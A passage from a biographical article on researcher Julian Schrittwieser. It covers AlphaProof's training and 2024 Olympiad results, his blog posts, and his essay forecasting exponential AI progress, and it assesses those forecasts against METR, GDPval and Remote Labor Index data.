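AlphaProof needed many different problems to train on. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but practising on a single theorem would teach a program little about the rest of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million versions in all. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The network learned only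 from the steps used in successful attempts.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to learn while it worked on them. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, including simpler cases and more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on these until it could prove the original. The team tested how much this helped on 258 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs), the leading competition for school students, and on problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates:

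| Average computing time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practice on variants let AlphaProof solve problems that a longer search had not, but it required a very large amount of computing. On the IMO problems, ten times as much practice raised the share solved by only 4.4 percentage points. With the most computing time, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

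### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's IMO. It solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, gave full marks to all four solutions.

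AlphaProof's solutions included problem 6, the hardest of the year, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Schrittwieser wrote on X that he was especially excited about this proof.

The students had two sessions of 4.5 hours, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved and AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem, so the translation had to be accurate. In tests before the competition, AlphaProof's own translation system had correctly translated only 60% of 50 IMO problems. However, in a side experiment it translated all three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, so the manual translation was probably less of an advantage than the extra time.

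For some problems, the system also had to find the answer before it could prove it. Gemini generated 500 possible answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them for problem 1 but only 7% for problem 6.

Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran led the development of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind lists Schrittwieser among sixteen people who made "key contributions" under them. He is eighth of 39 authors on the full paper, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, a year after he moved to Anthropic. On X he called AlphaProof "the final thing I worked on at DeepMind".

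DeepMind later used AlphaProof as a tool inside a larger system for research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that this system tried 353 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and solved 9. Two of the 9 had been open for 56 years, and computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem. By late 2026, AI systems were solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

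### Gemini

Very little is public about Schrittwieser's work on Gemini, which he describes on his X profile only as "Gemini RL". CSAuthors lists one Gemini paper under his name, the 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. That report has hundreds of authors, so it gives almost no idea of what he contributed.

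## Anthropic, the blog and the forecasts, since 2024

Schrittwieser joined Anthropic in late October 2024, three months after AlphaProof's result at the Olympiad. In *Joining Anthropic*, his blog post from that week, he wrote that he had long admired the people there and that Claude was the first LLM he had found himself using consistently. He was also impressed by the new Artifacts feature, which shows documents and small programs beside the conversation, and by Computer Use, then only days old, which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing.

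Much less is public about his work at Anthropic than about his work at DeepMind, because Anthropic releases its Claude models without the author lists and contribution statements that DeepMind's papers had. His title, member of technical staff, covers both engineers and researchers. In a short online profile, he describes the job as working out "how to train neural networks to be smarter and more helpful". He says he does it because he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will probably be the most important advance of our lifetime. His X profile still gave the same title in June 2026, and there is no public sign of a change since.

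### The blog and the X account

Schrittwieser's blog began at furidamu.org and is now at julian.ac. It has summaries of his papers and notes on his projects, including the program that generates the blog, which he wrote partly as an excuse to use the programming language Rust.

*Being Productive*, which he wrote before leaving DeepMind, is the most direct account of how he works. He wrote that in each year of the past decade he had submitted about 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), altering some 200,000 lines of code, and had reviewed about as many from other people. He was therefore submitting roughly four pull requests per working day, averaging 200 lines each. These figures fit the DeepMind papers that credit him with programming as well as algorithm design, though lines of code are a crude measure of contribution. His first piece of advice was to learn as much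 as possible about every layer of the system one works on. He also recommended asking how an idea could be proved bad, so that bad ideas take up as little time as possible.

In *The Strong Turing Test*, another post from his DeepMind years, Schrittwieser proposed a stricter version of Alan Turing's imitation game. In the usual version, a judge talks to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He objected that a computer could pass without being useful for any task. In his version, the judge picks the response they prefer each time, and the computer's goal is to be picked as often as possible. The test he later relied on for his forecasts works in much the same way.

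Schrittwieser wrote *Claude Code and Rust* about six months after joining Anthropic. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits and runs code by itself. He had worked with around a million lines of C++ and knew the tools for catching its bugs, but he thought it even better that Rust's compiler rejects many faulty programs outright. Bayburtsyan's *Coding Rust With Claude Code and Codex* (2025) cites his argument that this suits an agent working unsupervised because the compiler acts as an expert reviewer, rejecting bad edits. Bayburtsyan, who builds voice software in Rust, gives the example of a program that starts a second thread (a part that runs at the same time) and lets it use a list belonging to the first. The list might disappear while the second thread still needs it. Rust's compiler rejects the program, points to the error and suggests handing the list over to the new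 thread, so the agent can make that change and try again.

The Rust compiler's feedback is weaker than the feedback AlphaProof got from Lean, because a Rust program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Bayburtsyan therefore still recommends human review.

In two further posts, Schrittwieser tested a version of Python that can run several threads in parallel. He noted that machine-learning programs, especially RL programs, can easily be limited by the speed of Python rather than the speed of the chips that run the network. He found that threads sharing one list slowed each other down, and soon afterwards reported that a newer test version had fixed the problem. The posts suggest he was still thinking about the engineering of RL, though they do not describe any Anthropic system.

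Schrittwieser has posted on X as @Mononofu since 2007, but rarely. The account had 164 posts in June 2026, most of them announcing papers or blog posts. When Anthropic introduced Claude tools for the life sciences, he asked researchers what features would speed up their work and wrote that accelerating science was what excited him so much about AI.

### The essay on exponential growth

His most widely discussed post is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, published on 27 September 2025. He introduced it on X by saying that, as a researcher at a frontier lab, he was often surprised by how little public discussion reflected current AI progress.

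In the essay, Schrittwieser compares talk of an AI "bubble" with the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although the growth in cases already made it obvious. If cases double every three days, 100 become more than 100,000 in a month, but the total stays below 3,000 for the first two weeks. Schrittwieser thought people were making the same mistake with AI. They saw that it still made errors and concluded that it would never do the work properly, or they noticed little difference between two successive chatbots and concluded that progress had stopped.

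His first evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is 50%. It measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs.

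In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the longest horizon was about an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Schrittwieser pointed out that seven months had passed since the study, so anyone could check the trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had reached just over two hours, slightly above the trend.

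Software might be a special case, since it is the work AI developers know best, so Schrittwieser turned to GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations in nine industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Graders compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. Schrittwieser praised OpenAI for publishing a test won by a model from a competitor, Anthropic, where he worked. He also noted that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on it than their developers' benchmark scores had suggested.

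From these trends he made three forecasts:

- Models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.
- At least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026.
- Models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

He called this a relatively conservative extrapolation, but the first date does not follow from a seven-month doubling time. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or 14 months, so counting from August 2025 gives October 2026. GPT-5's horizon was already a little above two hours, which might make the date some weeks earlier, but not as early as midsummer. To reach eight hours by the end of June, horizons had to double about every five and a half months.

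There was some basis for expecting this, since METR had said in its study that growth might have sped up in 2024, and GPT-5 was above the trend. Others kept to the slower rate. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, used the seven-month figure and forecast a 50% success rate on a full day's work in early 2027.

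### The MAD Podcast

In October 2025 Schrittwieser discussed the essay with Matt Turck, an investor who hosts the MAD Podcast. The episode opens with Schrittwieser saying, "We're not seeing any slowdown." In his summary of the conversation, Turck refers to task lengths doubling every three to four months, well under the five and a half months that the first forecast required.

Much of the conversation was about why RL had become so important for LLMs. Learning to predict text gives a model broad knowledge, while RL trains it to complete tasks well, which is why Schrittwieser connected RL with the rise of agents. RL needs a reward, which Go supplies automatically but most work does not, so developers combine people's preferences, written marking criteria and automatic checks. He and Turck also discussed what happens when developers optimize for a test, since a model's GDPval score can improve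 more than its usefulness.

Schrittwieser and Turck discussed whether an LLM could produce its own move 37 and when AI might make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Their discussion of risk covered research into what happens inside neural networks and the role of safety testing in Anthropic's releases. In his summary, Turck describes the near future they discussed as one of fast but smooth progress, with AI complementing people's jobs more than replacing them one for one.

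### How the forecasts turned out

The first forecast came true early, at least by METR's measure. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By November METR had harder tasks, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Counting back at that rate gives about 11 hours at the end of June. Schrittwieser was therefore right to assume faster growth, and if anything he was too cautious.

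On GDPval, the second forecast also came true early. Because ties count in a model's favor, a model as good as the professionals should score at least 50%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, less than three months after the essay, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 the following March.

But GDPval tasks are easier to hand over than most jobs. PPC Land noted that they are well defined and entirely digital, with complete instructions, while much professional work involves colleagues, unfamiliar software and several rounds of revision. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, compared with nearly 29 hours for the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). The index uses real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and counts how often a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

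The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, a month after the essay. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is very rapid progress, but whether the second forecast has come true depends on the kind of work. AI matches experts on well-specified tasks that take about a day, but not yet on most of these longer projects.

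The third forecast is not due for another year. It looks likely to hold, at least in software, because METR already finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks.

### Objections to the argument

The Covid comparison has an obvious weakness, because epidemics stop growing exponentially once they begin to run out of people to infect, and the curve then bends into an S. Ge, Bastani and Bastani made a similar argument about AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that it had already passed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, they used the fit to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not offer it as a forecast of their own.

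METR's later figures are strong evidence against a slowdown at that point. After the inflection of an S-curve, each doubling should take longer than the last, but by November METR's doubling time was about half the original seven months. The wider point still holds, because nobody can tell from a trend where it will end, but Schrittwieser's forecasts required the growth to continue for only about two more years.

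A 50% success rate is a more serious problem for the claim about a full day's autonomous work. A model could meet that standard and still fail half of its day-long tasks, which few employers would call reliable. METR also calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For GPT-5 this was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

The usual reply, given in the CBMM talk, is that the 80% line has the same slope as the 50% line and reaches a given task length later, perhaps in 2028 for a full day. But the two horizons do not always rise together. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, raised the 50% horizon to 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, hardly better than GPT-5's, so it had improved at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

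METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. PPC Land reports that they average about 3 on a 16-point "messiness" scale, compared with 7 or 8 for normal software engineering. A model with an eight-hour horizon can therefore complete some clearly specified day-long tasks, but it cannot necessarily do a day of an engineer's usual work unsupervised.

Schrittwieser works for a company that benefits when people believe AI will keep improving. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026) reports that Anthropic's planned IPO is about to make its seven founders multibillionaires. Schrittwieser's own financial stake is not public.

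Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026, told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation. He still warned that "progress is not slowing", as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. This makes the belief that progress is continuing harder to dismiss as salesmanship, though Coxon may have picked up the company's assumptions while working there.

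It matters more that Schrittwieser used other organizations' data and gave dates that anyone could check, though he did choose which data to show. The essay left out METR's July 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. That result did not contradict the trend in time horizons, but it would have warned readers that a model's test results can greatly overstate its usefulness at work.
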